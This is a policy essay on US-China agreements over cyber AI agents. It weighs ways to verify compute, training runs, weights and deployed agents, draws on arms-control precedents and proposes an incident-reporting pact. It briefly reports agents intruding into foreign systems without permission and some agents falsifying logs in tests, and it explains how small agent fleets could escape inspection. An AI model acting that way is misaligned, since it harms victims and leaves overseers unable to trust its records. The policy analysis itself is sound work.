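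VOA found no mention of the new understanding in any written statement. In its account of the meeting, China says AI must stay under human control but names no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. A covert intrusion into a ministry's files probably wouldn't count as a major operation, even if an AI agent carried out all of it.

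### What an inspector could check

Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks verifying a comprehensive ban on AI is technically almost impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and the technology's rapid spread. His objection is persuasive for a comprehensive ban, but inspectors could check narrower rules at several points in an agent's life cycle.

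| What to check | Possible method | What the inspected side reveals | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Satellite images, power use, sales records and visits | Location and size of its sites | Yes, for large sites |
| Training runs | Records from chips and partial reruns of the training | Code, data and methods, unless a trusted computer does the checking | Mostly a proposal |
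| Stored weights | Digital fingerprints of declared files | Very little | Only for declared copies |
| Agents in use | Logs, network traffic and account records | Users' data, or a spy agency's targets | Only if the operator cooperates |

**Chips and data centres** are the easiest to observe. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ calculations, which is probably less than the largest runs now use. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, with 40% of that capacity doing useful work, completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellite images and power records would make such a building hard to hide, though a state could disguise its purpose or split the work between smaller sites.

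Counting chips in one country gives an incomplete picture. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres abroad, and American authorities are investigating alleged chip smuggling. Inspectors would therefore need sales records from chipmakers and cooperation from third countries. Those records could also help the United States enforce its export controls, which gives China a reason to oppose letting inspectors have them.

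**Training runs** are harder to check because a visitor who sees thousands of busy chips cannot tell what they are calculating. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method for finding out. The developer keeps its code, its training data and regular snapshots of the model's weights (its trained parameters). Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. An inspector later checks each fingerprint against the declared run, and a mismatch may reveal a hidden run. The inspector can also repeat the training from one snapshot to see whether it produces the next.

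The inspector needs to repeat only a small sample. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the stretches and the inspector reruns 30 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to allow small differences without letting a cheat exploit them. The inspector also can't tell from a record of the calculations what the model will do. To find out whether a lab had trained a model to attack networks, the inspector would also have to examine the model's training tasks, which are among the lab's most valuable secrets.

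One proposed solution is a computer that both governments examine before use. The developer would load its records, and the machine would report only whether the run had followed the rules. Each government would have to convince itself that the other had not tampered with the hardware.

Stored weights are much harder to inspect. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a declared file has not changed, but changing one number in a copy gives it a completely different fingerprint. A lab can show that it has a file but cannot prove that it has no others. This rules out any agreement that requires proof that a state has destroyed a dangerous model.

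Agents in use are easier to hide than a training run because they need far less computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. One server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has enough memory to run it, so running the model takes about one four-thousandth of the chips that trained it. If each server could handle 50 agents at once, a group as large as the 700 that attacked Hugging Face would need 14 servers. They would fit in a small room, and their electricity use would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

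An inspector could read an operator's logs, but those also contain customers' data. A spy agency's logs would reveal its targets, so no agency would hand them over. The logs also have to be kept where the agents can't alter them, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records in small tests. A victim sees only network traffic, and an agent's traffic can look like a skilled person's.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed case that verification is possible. It describes six largely independent ways to check rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Combining these methods matters more than perfecting any one of them. If each independently had a 30% chance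 of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If fear of punishment kept everyone silent, only the three technical methods would remain, and the chance would fall to 66%.

Much of the technology for checking compliance does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Some commercial chips can already verify which software they are running. But a government that controls the building where the chips are housed can take them apart, and most designs are meant to stop less powerful attackers. Trust in such features is also low. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking the location of exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

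With today's methods, states could verify that each side had declared its largest data centres. Within several years, they might be able to check that large training runs stay within limits. Neither check would find a small group of agents running on private machines, and those agents could use any model whose weights someone had stolen or published.

### Countries without labs

Many victims of agents are in countries that build few advanced models and would have little influence over an agreement between the countries that build many. Australia had to wait twelve weeks for a warning. Just Security describes an operation in which attackers used Claude for a month against several Mexican government agencies. Taiwan reported an AI-assisted attack in August and suspected that people linked to China had carried it out. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so it might have no vote even in a negotiation open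 to every member state.

The channel announced in September runs only between Washington and Beijing. If an American lab's agent entered a Mexican ministry's computer systems, neither government would have to tell Mexico. Washington might prefer to keep quiet to protect the company, and Beijing to avoid revealing how it knew. According to 玉渊谭天, China wants more countries to have a voice in the talks, but its dispute with Taiwan shows how selectively a large state could apply that principle.

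Small groups of states can agree faster, but states left out of the talks may refuse to join. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to settle the final terms of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. More than 100 states eventually joined, but China and France, which had not taken part in the talks, refused to sign. China called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers, and it tested its first bomb the next year.

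An agreement on AI would be quicker to reach with few negotiators but weaker if it benefited only them. States could let a few governments negotiate while extending protection to other countries. For example, the United States and China could write the first rules for themselves and still promise to warn any victim, whether or not its government had joined. Countries without AI labs would benefit immediately and could ask for votes on later changes. This would not be fully fair, since the two largest powers would still choose what counted as an incident, but waiting for almost 200 governments to agree would leave victims without this protection.

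### Agreements at the speed of AI

The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981 and signed a treaty in December 1987. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double more than fifteen times during a negotiation that long. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but rules written for agents at the start of such a negotiation would be useless by the end.

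Rules that set a capability threshold are the most likely to become outdated. A treaty that defined dangerous agents by their success on a particular test might soon cover every new model, or miss one that was dangerous in some other way. A duty to warn a victim lasts longer because it depends on what happened, regardless of how capable the agent is.

Governments can also act quickly when a disaster has just shown them what they need. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, and Sweden learned of the accident when workers at one of its power stations set off radiation alarms. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It took effect a month later. On the same trend, cyber agents would improve about twofold in five months,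 a change that is much easier to plan for.

States signed the notification convention quickly because it required so little of them. It does not limit what any state can build, and it has no inspectors.

### How rivals have made agreements before

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each allowed the other's inspectors to visit bases, watch missiles being destroyed and station themselves permanently outside a missile factory. At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which still made a similar but permitted missile, American inspectors used an imaging machine to see inside containers leaving the gate.

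This was possible partly because the missiles were large, came from known factories and needed special vehicles. Each side gave the other a list of what it had, which satellites could help confirm. Because the treaty eliminated the whole category, a single banned missile was proof of a violation, and inspectors did not have to work out its purpose. Both leaders also wanted an agreement, and each country would still have thousands of other nuclear weapons if the other cheated.

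Large training clusters share some of these features, since they are visible, expensive and dependent on a few suppliers, but finished agents share almost none. Someone can copy an agent's file in minutes, so there is no production site to inspect, and an agent with a legitimate purpose can be identical to one used for attack. States also cannot simply ban all agents, because companies and defenders rely on them.

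The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a closer and less encouraging precedent. Germs, like cyber agents, can serve peaceful or hostile purposes, copy themselves and be developed in small laboratories. The convention banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A ban on offensive agents without good verification could fail in the same way, leaving states that obeyed it at a disadvantage.

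Even good verification does not make an agreement permanent. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The pessimists are therefore right about a general ban on cyber agents for now. But the missile treaty gives some hope for rules on large data centres, if inspectors get better tools and both governments want them.

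Rivals have also made useful agreements without inspectors. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could start a war. Neither had to reveal where its weapons were or accept limits on them. Each had a strong reason to report a real accident, because silence could make the other side think it was under attack.

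### An agreement to report incidents

An AI version of the 1971 promise is probably the smallest agreement worth having. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes, notes that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A workable agreement could have five terms:

1. A government that learns that a company's agent has entered a foreign system without permission warns the victim's government within a day.
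2. The warning contains what the victim needs to find and remove the agent, but does not have to describe the model or how the lab trained it.
3. Governments do not have to report their own spying. They must still warn one another immediately if an agent they operate gets out of control and might disrupt a hospital or a nuclear command system.
4. Any country can join, and members also warn victims in countries that have not.
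5. Technical officials update the list of reportable incidents every six months, without a new treaty.

The third term would be the hardest to accept, because an agency would have to admit that it had an agent near such a system. But if it stayed silent, a nuclear power might have to interpret an unexplained failure during a crisis. A government could warn the other country's leader directly, as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution recommended to VOA for incidents involving nuclear command.

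None of this works unless governments themselves learn about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, tells VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. Neither country's national law clearly requires this yet. In the United States, Congress could require companies to report, or Trump could ask the signatories of the White House accord to promise to do so.

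Victims would sometimes discover intrusions themselves, so checking this agreement would not require inspectors to enter labs. If victims discovered one in five, a government that hid five incidents would face a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one would be exposed. Exposure is a weak penalty, but it may be enough to deter a state that gains little from hiding a company's accident. The agreement would not cover deliberate attacks or agents whose operators nobody could identify.

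A dishonest government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The required details would discourage this, because the victim could use them to lock the agent out and check the story against its own records. Repeated "accidents" at military sites would stop being believable. A government might also refuse to answer a warning. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Each side would therefore need technical staff on duty who could receive a warning without waiting for political approval.

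The two militaries are building some habits that would help. In November they held talks in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though progress has been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet in December for the fourth time this year. They could make the AI channel usable by agreeing on what counts as an incident, how soon it must be reported and which office in each capital takes the call.
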